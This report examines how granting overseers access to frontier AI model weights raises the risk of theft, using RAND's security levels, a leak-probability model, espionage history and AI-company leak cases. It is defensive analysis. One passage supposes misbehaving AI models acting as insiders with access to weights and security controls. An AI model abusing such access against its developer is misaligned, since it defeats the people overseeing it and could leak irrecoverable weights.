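# Security costs of granting oversight staff access to frontier model weights

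## Model weights, overseers and levels of access

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training. A developer begins with an architecture, which fixes how many numbers the model has and how they combine. Training on very large amounts of text and other data then adjusts the numbers until the model performs well. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the developer's computers calculate a reply from the question and the weights. The weights of the largest models fill terabytes of storage, but they are files that can be copied. Anyone who has a copy and suitable computers can run the model, or train it further and change how it behaves.

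Most developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models keep the models' weights secret. People who oversee these developers sometimes need to see more than a model's answers, and each person or computer given this extra access adds another way the weights could leak.

### What a thief gains

The weights of a frontier model are the product of computing power, data and know-how. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, quoted reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. A thief avoids the cost of training but needs computers to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the architecture, but an engineer could memorise it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it anyway.

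A thief also escapes many of the developer's safeguards against harmful answers. Filters on questions and replies, usage logs and account closures work only when the model runs on the developer's servers, and further training can erode the refusals built into the model itself. RAND judged misuse "without restrictions or monitoring" to be "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights.

Nobody can recall a copy of a model's weights after it leaves the developer's control. A developer can cancel a password to a hosted model, because every use passes through its servers, but a copied file works without them. Deleting one copy doesn't rule out others. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that ranked among the most capable of its time. Its notes point to a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

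### Who the overseers are

An overseer is a person whose job is to check a developer's models and conduct, and who does not build the models. Overseers work for very different employers.

In one case, still hypothetical, several states would build frontier models in a joint laboratory, with an internal safety authority that answers to someone other than the head of research. The laboratory would pay the overseers, and they would work on its computers in its guarded buildings, so they would be easy to screen and watch. But they would also be colleagues of the people they check, and an overseer on loan from a member state may feel a second loyalty to a government that would like the weights for itself.

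Government testing bodies already exist. Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study from the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. Government overseers can also come from intelligence agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, has a key role in Washington's voluntary testing programme, and its deputy director wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A developer might reasonably trust a measurement scientist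 but hesitate over an intelligence officer, and a foreign partner in a joint laboratory would be even more reluctant.

Then there are outside evaluators, organisations separate from both the developer and the state. Hurel and colleagues list four:

- METR, which measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks alone
- Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend
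- Irregular, which concentrates on cybersecurity
- the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing

External evaluators have their own offices and computers, and one organisation may test models from several rival companies. Its staff have less reason than a developer's own employees to protect any single developer, and may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

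### How deep the access goes

An overseer's access to a model is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box, depending on how much of the model the overseer can see. With black-box access, the overseer sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but can't see the calculation in between. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or the right to fine-tune the model (train it further), which testers do to bring out hidden abilities. White-box access gives full use of the internals, including activations, the values a model computes while processing an input, and gradients, which measure how a result would change if those values or the weights changed.

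An evaluator with deep access to a model may still achieve little in two days with no documentation. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes three access levels that combine depth of access with information and time.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | Suggested for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
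| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, including to versions without refusal training or filters; the model's written reasoning | Minimal: standing instructions, topics in the training data, safety measures | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and filter responses | Adds test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
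| AL3 (white-box) | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the filters themselves | Adds a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or a release decision that hangs on the result |

Actual access has lagged behind the scale. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that, as of January 2026, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model, so researchers had tried AL3 only on models with public weights. They consider AL2 feasible now with little added security risk, but say this is a judgement based on public information about what companies do.

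The labels are also imprecise. The same paper's general classification counts viewing activations as grey-box access, but its list of access levels allows it only at AL3, not at AL2. Two parties who sign a contract for "grey-box access" could therefore disagree about whether the tester may inspect the model's internals at all.

### Possession and hosted access

None of these labels specifies where the weights are stored, which affects the risk of theft more than the depth of access does. Hurel and colleagues define white-box access as "full access to model weights, architecture, training data and development documentation", which seems to mean giving the evaluator the files. Charnock and colleagues define it by what the evaluator can do, and point out that a developer can provide much of this access while keeping the weights on its own servers, through an application programming interface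 (API), a software connection that takes requests and returns results. The developer can also invite the evaluator to work on site.

An overseer has *possession* when a copy of the weights is on a system the overseer controls. An overseer has *hosted access* when the weights stay on the developer's or a custodian's machines and the overseer runs computations there.

An overseer who holds a copy of the weights also has white-box access, since they can run any computation on them. The developer can no longer restrict what the overseer does with that copy, and its security depends on the overseer's building, staff and computers. With hosted access, the developer can set any level of access. It can let an overseer read activations without letting them download the weights, and it can log each request, slow the connection or cut it off.

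Hosted access also carries risks. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture. They warn that activations and gradients make reverse engineering easier and could allow someone to recover some of the parameters or even the weights. Reconstructing part of a model from its responses is still much harder than copying a file one already has. An attacker who steals an overseer's login may also gain access to the developer's systems.

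### RAND's five security levels

People in the field mostly rate the security of model weights on a scale that RAND built from published evidence and interviews with 32 experts. Each security level (SL) corresponds to a class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack at random |
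| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount such operations over 100 times a year |
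| SL5 | The top institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for oversight. In security terms, an insider is anyone with authorised access who could cause a leak, on purpose or not, so an overseer with access to the weights is an insider. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer at SL2 that gives overseers access to the weights is therefore adding insiders without defences designed to address them.

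Higher security levels cost much more to achieve. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and in 2024 it wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND offers the levels as a benchmark and explicitly says they are not a compliance regime.

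The scale applies to each place where weights are held, and giving an overseer its own copy creates a new one. RAND lists "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model independently, among the five settings where weights need protection. An overseer's copy would fall into this category, and it would be hard to reconcile with RAND's advice to centralise copies on a few monitored systems.

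### The rules, and what they leave open

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out safety and security commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix requires independent external evaluators. According to an encyclopaedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory is exempt only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations and calls for "appropriate" access, but does not say what "appropriate" means in practice. They intend their three access levels to fill this gap, and acknowledge that other readings of the Code are possible. The phrase "sufficient technical access", sometimes used in the same discussions,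 comes from AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations.

The European Commission can also become an overseer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026 and include requesting access to models.

In the United States the arrangements are voluntary. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 for tests before release. CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The tests take place in classified environments, on models with reduced or absent safeguards, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.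 This could mean that government computers hold the weights (possession) or that testers use a secured connection to the developer's machines (hosted access), but the report does not specify which.

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before those models go to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The framework must include suitable rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the protection of the developer's intellectual property. So the order treats the government's own reviewers as a possible source of leaks. It does not mention weights, and it rules out reading these provisions as authority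 for mandatory licensing.

The details are in the framework, which the White House has kept private. On 4 August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people with knowledge of White House briefings, described storage in "high-security environments", detailed logs of who opens the models, and limits on access by "employees" during the 30 days. It did not specify whose environments or whose employees. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) interpreted the limit as applying to the developer's own staff. If so, the only reported restriction on people would not apply to the overseers. The review will involve officials from across the administration, which suggests more reviewers than CAISI alone would supply.

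These accounts deserve some caution because the companies could not copy or photograph the final document and their staff were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. Its sources still listed "who has access to or reviews the models" among the unanswered questions. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) had noted that it was also unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked whether it ruled out sharing models with other governments.

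Under the public wording of its agreement, an American developer could meet its obligations by giving oversight staff either a login or a hard drive containing the weights. The European Code leaves the form of access open to dispute. For any particular grant of access, the question is how much it increases the risk of theft and improves detection.

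## How each added person changes the risk of a leak

Giving ten overseers access to a laboratory's weights can nearly double the yearly chance that the weights will leak through a person, or barely change it, depending mostly on how many people already have access.

### How a person becomes a leak

Some people steal files they can access because they want money or a better job, or because they hold a grudge. Overseers can also have a motive specific to their role, since an inspector who believes a developer is hiding something dangerous may copy files as proof and consider this responsible.

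A foreign state may also recruit someone with access, or threaten their relatives until they cooperate. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that developers report whether they train staff to recognise coercion and give them a confidential way to report it. These measures help less with an overseer on loan from a government, because that government doesn't need to recruit them. Arms control has a precedent. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications.

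An attacker who steals a login doesn't need the owner's consent. Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches found that about a fifth began with credential abuse. The thief can also be a colleague. The National Security Agency told Congress in 2014 that one of its civilian employees had typed a password into Edward Snowden's computer, and that Snowden had captured it without the employee's knowledge.

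Staff can create a risk of a leak through carelessness, even when no attacker has targeted them. Someone might send a file to a home account to finish work at the weekend, or hold a door open for a stranger.

Finally, people can keep their access after they leave. In 2022 the payments company Block disclosed that a former employee had downloaded reports on customers of its Cash App service after leaving, and it contacted about 8.2 million people about the incident. This is especially likely to happen with outside evaluators, because they change often. If an organisation sends a new team of five to each of six reviews, somebody has to close thirty accounts.

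### The arithmetic

Let n be the number of people at the laboratory who can reach the weights, and p the chance that any one of them leaks within a year, by whatever route. One person keeps the weights safe with probability 1 − p. If people act independently, all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Now add m overseers, each with a yearly probability q of leaking. They raise the risk by

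(1 − p)^n × [1 − (1 − q)^m]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one overseer leaks the weights. The factor in front is the chance that nobody at the laboratory does, so the formula excludes years in which the weights would have leaked anyway.

Suppose, for illustration, that p and q are both 0.001 per person per year and that there are ten overseers.

| Laboratory staff with access | Yearly risk without overseers | Added by ten overseers | Relative increase |
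|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.99 percentage points | 99% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.95 percentage points | 19% |
| 200 | 18.1% | 0.81 percentage points | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.37 percentage points | 0.6% |

Adding overseers raises the risk of a leak proportionally more at a laboratory that has kept its own access list short. A laboratory that lets 200 people reach the weights has a weak case for keeping ten overseers out on security grounds, because it could cancel the increase by withdrawing access from ten of its researchers. If a laboratory has already cut its list to ten, adding ten overseers with the same rights would double its risk, and it could offset that only by removing everyone already on the list.

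In percentage points, the overseers add about the same risk at both laboratories, 0.81 at the lax one and 0.99 at the strict one, so the relative figures can mislead. The strict laboratory has removed 17 points of risk by cutting its own access, and the overseers add back about one. It's still far safer than the lax laboratory without any overseers. The lax laboratory, with 200 insiders, should next reduce risk by shortening its own access list, while the strict one, with ten, has to get at least part of its next reduction from the overseers' terms of access.

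If each person's chance of leaking the weights is small, a laboratory that gives access to m overseers must revoke it for about m × q/p researchers to keep its total risk from rising, where q is the chance that an overseer leaks and p is the chance that a researcher does. If overseers were twice as likely to leak as researchers, admitting ten overseers would mean revoking access for about twenty researchers.

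Risk also builds up over the years, and a leak of weights is permanent. Over five years, the chance of at least one leak would be 4.9% with the ten insiders alone and 9.5% with ten overseers added, unless the model stopped being worth stealing in the meantime.

### Unequal and connected people

Some insiders are riskier than others. Averages still work reasonably well in the formula, because for small probabilities the total risk is close to the sum of everyone's individual risks. But one person can account for most of that sum. Suppose nine overseers each have a 0.05% chance of causing a leak in a year, and a tenth, whom a foreign intelligence service is actively pursuing, has a 2% chance. Together they have a 2.4% chance of a leak in a year, more than twice that of ten people at 0.1% each, and most of it comes from the tenth person. The choice of overseers may therefore matter more to a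 laboratory's risk than whether it admits eight or ten.

The assumption that insiders leak independently is worse. They share managers, grievances, login systems and enemies, so if one leaks, others probably have a higher chance of leaking too. The formula therefore overstates the risk for large groups. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the laboratory faces little threat and p is 0.0001, and a 10% chance that a capable state has made it a priority and p is 0.0091. The average is still 0.001, but the yearly risk with 200 people falls from 18% to about 10%, because leaks are concentrated in the second case. In that case, the 200-person laboratory has an 84% chance of a leak within the year. With ten people, the overall risk stays close to 1%.

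Overseers from one organisation share a weakness that the formula leaves out. If an attacker breaks into the system that issues their logins, all ten are compromised at once. Suppose this has a 2% chance of happening in a year. The first overseer from that organisation then adds 2% plus 0.1% of personal risk, and each further colleague adds only about 0.1%. On these numbers, ten overseers from one institution are much safer than one from each of ten institutions. This is a problem for an international laboratory in which every member state wants its own inspector.

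The formula also assumes that overseers only add risk, but they might reduce p among the laboratory's own staff, for instance by noticing that somebody has access without a reason. With 200 insiders, a 5% fall in p would offset the risk added by ten overseers. With ten insiders, the same ten overseers would have to eliminate the staff's risk. No study has measured such an effect in an AI laboratory, and most overseers look for dangerous models, so it would be unwise to count on it.

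AI models can be insiders too. Delaney and colleagues treat misbehaving models as the same kind of threat as disloyal staff, since a model working inside a company may have access to weights and security controls. If an overseer works through AI agents and gives them the overseer's own permissions, those agents count toward m.

### What history offers as a value for p

No evidence supports the value of 0.001. Several bodies of historical evidence give a rough idea of the possible range, which is very wide.

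The longest record concerns espionage by Americans. In a 2017 study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, Katherine Herbig counted 209 individuals between 1947 and 2015, or about three a year. More than four million people held US security clearances in 2015, which implies a rate of roughly one in a million per person per year. This estimate is crude because the number of clearances varied over the decades and some of the 209 never held one.

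In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes modelled how long a group could keep a secret. He estimated the chance of exposure per person from three secrets that did come out: the NSA surveillance that Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee syphilis study, and a scandal over forensic evidence at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a plot with around 2,500 members has a 5% chance of exposure within five years. Grimes could not include secrets that never came out, and he counted disclosures of wrongdoing, which have different motives from the theft of something valuable.

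The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives a far higher figure. Historians have identified four Soviet spies at its Los Alamos laboratory (Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer). If, in round numbers, 2,500 people worked there for two years, the rate was four spies in 5,000 person-years, or 0.0008 per person per year. Counting the whole project adds a fifth spy, George Koval, who worked at its Oak Ridge and Dayton sites, but it also raises the number of people on the payroll to roughly 125,000, so the rate over the same two years falls to 0.00002. The right figure depends on who counts as having access to the secret.

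| Basis for the rate | Yearly rate per person | Risk with 10 people | Risk with 200 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| American espionage cases, 1947–2015 | about 0.000001 | 0.001% | 0.02% |
| Grimes's exposed secrets | about 0.000004 | 0.004% | 0.08% |
| Whole Manhattan Project | about 0.00002 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| Los Alamos alone | about 0.0008 | 0.8% | 15% |

The highest rate is about 800 times the lowest, and none of the rates applies directly to an AI laboratory. They count only spies and leakers who were caught or later identified. The public learned of Hall in the 1990s and of Seborer in 2019, so a count made in 1960 would have missed half of the Los Alamos group. Most of the four million Americans with clearances never handle anything that a foreign intelligence service would risk an agent for, which lowers the average. Clearance holders have also passed a government investigation, which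 an AI company's staff normally have not. The Los Alamos spies acted largely out of sympathy for a wartime ally, a motive that may have no close equivalent today.

Los Alamos is still the nearest match in one respect, because it concentrated a very valuable secret in a small community that a capable state had decided to penetrate. If a frontier laboratory is in that position, 0.001 is a sensible planning figure. Otherwise, it overstates the danger from deliberate spies many times over, although it also has to cover careless people and stolen logins, which the espionage counts leave out.

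Fuchs came to Los Alamos with the British scientific mission, and the Americans relied on British assurances about him. This is the part of the history most relevant to oversight, because a joint AI laboratory that let each member state vouch for its own inspectors would repeat that arrangement.

### Cases at AI companies

The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted both began with outsiders who had a copy. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later a download link appeared on the message board 4chan. Nobody has publicly established who posted it. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer.

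Neither leak involved an overseer, but an evaluator who receives a copy of the weights would be in much the same position as Mistral's customer or the researchers who received LLaMA from Meta. The comparison is imperfect because Meta gave LLaMA to a large and loosely checked group, and neither company guarded its model the way a laboratory would guard its most dangerous one. Still, both leaks suggest that p can be well above one in a thousand when people with little to lose hold copies of the weights.

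The best-documented theft by an employee was of material about the chips and software behind Google's AI data centres, not model weights. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since placed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

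Ding took more than 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to a personal Google Cloud account, according to court records cited in Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Although the judge found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, Google found these uploads only after Ding had resigned in December 2023, when it searched his network activity history, according to the indictment. The indictment also alleges that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while he was in China, which made him appear to be at work. The colleague's favour helped to hide the theft, which is one way the risks from different insiders are connected.

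The most recent case is still an accusation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked for the company since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) states that he is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. The complaint alleges that he had no authority to use the room and that security cameras recorded him near it on several dates. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says it filmed him entering and checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed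 him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

Officials have implied much more than Alfozan is charged with. The director of national intelligence responded to his arrest by speaking of protecting American technology from "foreign threats". Prosecutors later told the court that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife and son to leave the country the day after the arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*). His lawyers replied that he had bought the family one-way tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for a stay during his paternity leave.

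In November the judge released him on a $1 million bond, saying "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors said the investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial begins in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

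If the allegations are true, n is harder to define, because Alfozan was not on the list of people allowed into that room. The list of working logins is a fair first estimate of who could leak the weights, but the group who could leak spoken information is closer to everyone with a badge for the building, including visiting overseers who never access the weights.

None of these cases involved an overseer, but this is weak evidence because outside evaluators have had almost no white-box access to closed models. By a standard statistical rule, if a group goes N person-years without a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N, at 95% confidence. A year without a leak among a hundred overseers would show only that q is probably below 3%. It would take 3,000 leak-free person-years to support a figure of 0.001.

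### Vetting

Background checks try to keep risky people from getting access. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists, includes vetting designed for access to sensitive AI among the field's priorities, though not among the ten that its experts rated most important. Vetting is difficult because spies are rare and tests are imperfect.

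In its 2003 report on the polygraph, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, taking a test more accurate than the council thought real polygraphs were likely to be. If examiners set the threshold low enough to catch eight of the spies, they also fail about 1,600 innocent people, so only one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they raise the threshold until only about 40 innocent people fail, eight of the ten spies pass.

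If an employer turned away everyone who failed the stricter test, two spies would remain among roughly 8,400 people. The rate would drop from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,200. That is a real gain, but it would be absurd for a company with 10,000 staff to lose a sixth of them to achieve it. An oversight body with ten posts could more easily turn away everyone who fails, at least if it has more than ten good candidates. It would still often reject people wrongly, because with ten innocent candidates there is an 83% chance that at least one fails.

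It therefore matters who does the vetting. A developer that can veto overseers on security grounds without giving reasons can also remove those who ask difficult questions, and this would be hard to detect because so many innocent people fail the vetting. A separate body could run the checks and hear appeals. In a laboratory run jointly by several countries, every inspector is foreign to most of them, so nearly everyone would fail a test that counts foreign ties against a candidate.

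Vetting also becomes less reliable over time, because a check at hiring can't detect somebody whom a state approaches three years later. It does little about people who are loyal but careless. Later checks can fail too. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. Delaney and colleagues therefore ask developers to report both how they screen new staff and how they identify and handle worrying behaviour among existing staff. They warn that foreign agents remain hard to catch even with world-class personnel security.

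### The two-person rule

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or attend a sensitive action, such as copying weights. The NSA announced one for its system administrators after Snowden's disclosures, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it required two-party authorisation for access to model weights.

If each of ten people independently has a 0.001 chance of turning in a year, the chance that both members of a given pair turn is 0.001 squared, or one in a million. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, so the chance that at least one pair turns is about 0.0045%, compared with 1% when any one of the ten can act alone. On paper, requiring two people to act together appears to cut the risk by a factor of more than 200.

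Someone who wants to steal the weights will look for a partner, pressure one, or trick one into approving a request that looks routine, so the two approvals aren't independent. If such a person has a one-in-ten chance overall of getting a second approval from among nine colleagues, the yearly risk is about 1% × 0.1, or 0.1%. That is a tenth of the risk without the rule, but more than twenty times the risk calculated by assuming independence. If the second person approves everything without reading it, the rule adds almost no protection. An attacker who has stolen two logins can supply both approvals alone.

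Adding overseers increases the number of possible pairs faster than the number of people. Ten staff can form 45 pairs, but adding ten overseers raises the total to 190. The laboratory can limit the number to 100 by requiring each pair to consist of one employee and one overseer. More importantly, the two people then answer to different employers and have less reason to do each other favours.

Used this way, overseers might lower the laboratory's total risk. In the worked example, the risk with ten staff acting alone is 1%. If no one could touch the weights without an overseer's approval, and a thief on either side had a one-in-twenty chance of recruiting someone on the other, the risk with all twenty people would be about 2% × 0.05, or 0.1%. The one-in-twenty figure is a guess, but the arrangement would be riskier than ten employees with no rule only if the chance exceeded one in two. It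 wouldn't necessarily be safer than a two-person rule among the staff alone, which also gave 0.1% above. It would also make the overseers part of the laboratory's daily operations, and they might be reluctant to hold up work by refusing.

### Credentials that expire

An overseer doesn't need a login that works all year. Charnock and colleagues propose access levels that start at 20 business days, about 8% of a working year. If risk were proportional to time, ten overseers with access for only those days would add about 0.08 percentage points to the strict laboratory's 1%, instead of the 0.99 they would add with year-round access.

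Whether the risk of a leak is proportional to the length of access depends on how the leak happens. Time limits on access work very well against forgotten accounts, and fairly well against stolen passwords, which stop working before the thief has had long to use them. They also give a foreign intelligence service less time to find and approach somebody. But they do little to stop a person who arrives intending to steal the weights, because one afternoon may be enough, and they do nothing about a copy that the overseer already holds.

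Ding's case shows how much an employee's last weeks matter. Prosecutors say he downloaded files to his own computer shortly before resigning. According to the indictment, Google suspended his network access only after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a start-up. An evaluator's contract usually specifies their last day, so the developer can set the login to expire automatically on that date.

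### Insiders with a state behind them

Developers don't claim to be able to stop every insider. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, the company's security standard at the time, because "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Delaney and colleagues take "sophisticated insiders" to include people who work with a state's intelligence service.

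A company chooses its own employees and can watch them every day. It will usually know less about an overseer whom a government or another firm selected. Controls designed for ordinary thieves may not stop a state's agent in either group, so the company would need to rely on limiting what any one login can do.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers tell regulators how many people can query a model, how many can fine-tune it and how many can access its weights. That would give outsiders a value for n, which developers don't normally publish. But their guide asks for counts of employees and contractors, so a developer could report correctly and still leave out overseers such as government inspectors, who are neither.

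The guide also proposes that developers describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, since a malicious insider could use the details to get past them. Regulators read that annex, so an oversight body that also inspects models should not give it to staff who can access the weights.

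## How each added copy and computer changes the risk of theft

Letting an overseer log in to a developer's existing computers adds one person who could leak the weights. Giving the overseer a copy also adds a computer and the people who run it. A server at an evaluator's office needs administrators, who can often read anything on its disks, and somebody to back it up and repair it. These people never inspect the model, but they count as insiders in the formula for the yearly chance of a leak. Ten overseers with their own server might add five such support staff, whose names the developer may never learn.

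The computer also has weaknesses that don't depend on who uses it. Its software has flaws, its suppliers may have access to it, and its network link gives attackers a way in. RAND cites the breach of the American retailer Target, in which attackers broke into a heating and ventilation contractor and used its access to Target's network. The attackers who breached LastPass, a password manager, exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. An overseer's analysis laptop could give attackers a similar opening even if it never holds the weights, because it may hold a login for the machines that do.

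### Which attacks a new copy multiplies

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories. The table shows how a second system holding the weights, or one more user on the existing system, adds to the risk in each category. The categories and counts are RAND's, but the comparison is an inference from its definitions.

| Category | Vectors | A second system adds | One more user on the existing system adds |
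|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | More machines and software to patch | Little, beyond the user's own device |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Administrator and service accounts | One more login |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | A second set of controls to break | Nothing |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | An extra copy, with its own settings and backups | Little, unless the user gets a special way in |
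| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Another installation of AI software, which often has flaws | More chances to reconstruct or imitate the model from its responses |
| Eavesdropping and reaching isolated networks | 3 | More cables and equipment to tap | Little |
| Physical access | 7 | Another building to break into | Little, if the user works at a site that already has guards |
| Supply chain | 3 | More vendors | Little |
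| Human intelligence (bribery, extortion, planted staff) | 5 | Administrators, technicians and guards | One more person to recruit |

A second system gives attackers openings in all nine categories of attack. An extra user mostly adds risk in two of them, credentials and human intelligence, which contain nine of the 38 attack vectors. Each extra login also gives an attacker more chances to use two other vectors, reconstructing the model from its responses and training an imitation of it, for a total of eleven.

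Some attacks are much more likely than others, so these counts don't measure the danger. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They also thought that eight of the 38 vectors were probably beyond anyone less capable than a leading state-backed group. For a developer worried mainly about criminals, an extra user may therefore account for a larger share of the risk than eleven out of 38.

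Hurel and colleagues rated access to a model's computing infrastructure as harder to control than access to its answers, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts about outside evaluators. They rated the risks of stolen credentials and of access that outlasts its permission as medium for evaluators who can only query the model, and high for those with access to the infrastructure. They called infrastructure access the "hardest to detect and revoke". They describe the ratings as indicative, and they did not consider government regulators.

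The risk of theft also depends on where a second copy is kept. RAND warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of cyber or physical operations on their own soil. It lists armed break-ins and military takeover among the ways weights could be stolen. If a joint international laboratory gave every member state its own copy, the risk for all of them could depend largely on the least trustworthy government.

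### Few copies on closely watched systems

RAND advises developers to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored, restricted systems. It introduces this advice at SL2 because many other controls depend on it. A developer can't log who opens a copy it has forgotten about, and RAND mentions copies that are easy to forget, such as backups, snapshots left over from training, and files that a researcher meant to keep only briefly. Other industries have lost data this way. Attackers took Uber's user data from backups in a less secure environment, and a thief stole a laptop onto which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee had copied the records of 17.5 million people.

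The requirements become stricter at higher security levels. At SL2, developers keep weights only on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. At SL3, they use dedicated machines. At SL5, they keep weights that aren't in production use on a completely isolated network, with rules that stop even approved people from taking large amounts of data out of the room. An evaluator with its own copy would have to meet the same standard as the developer, which would be hard for an organisation with a few dozen staff.

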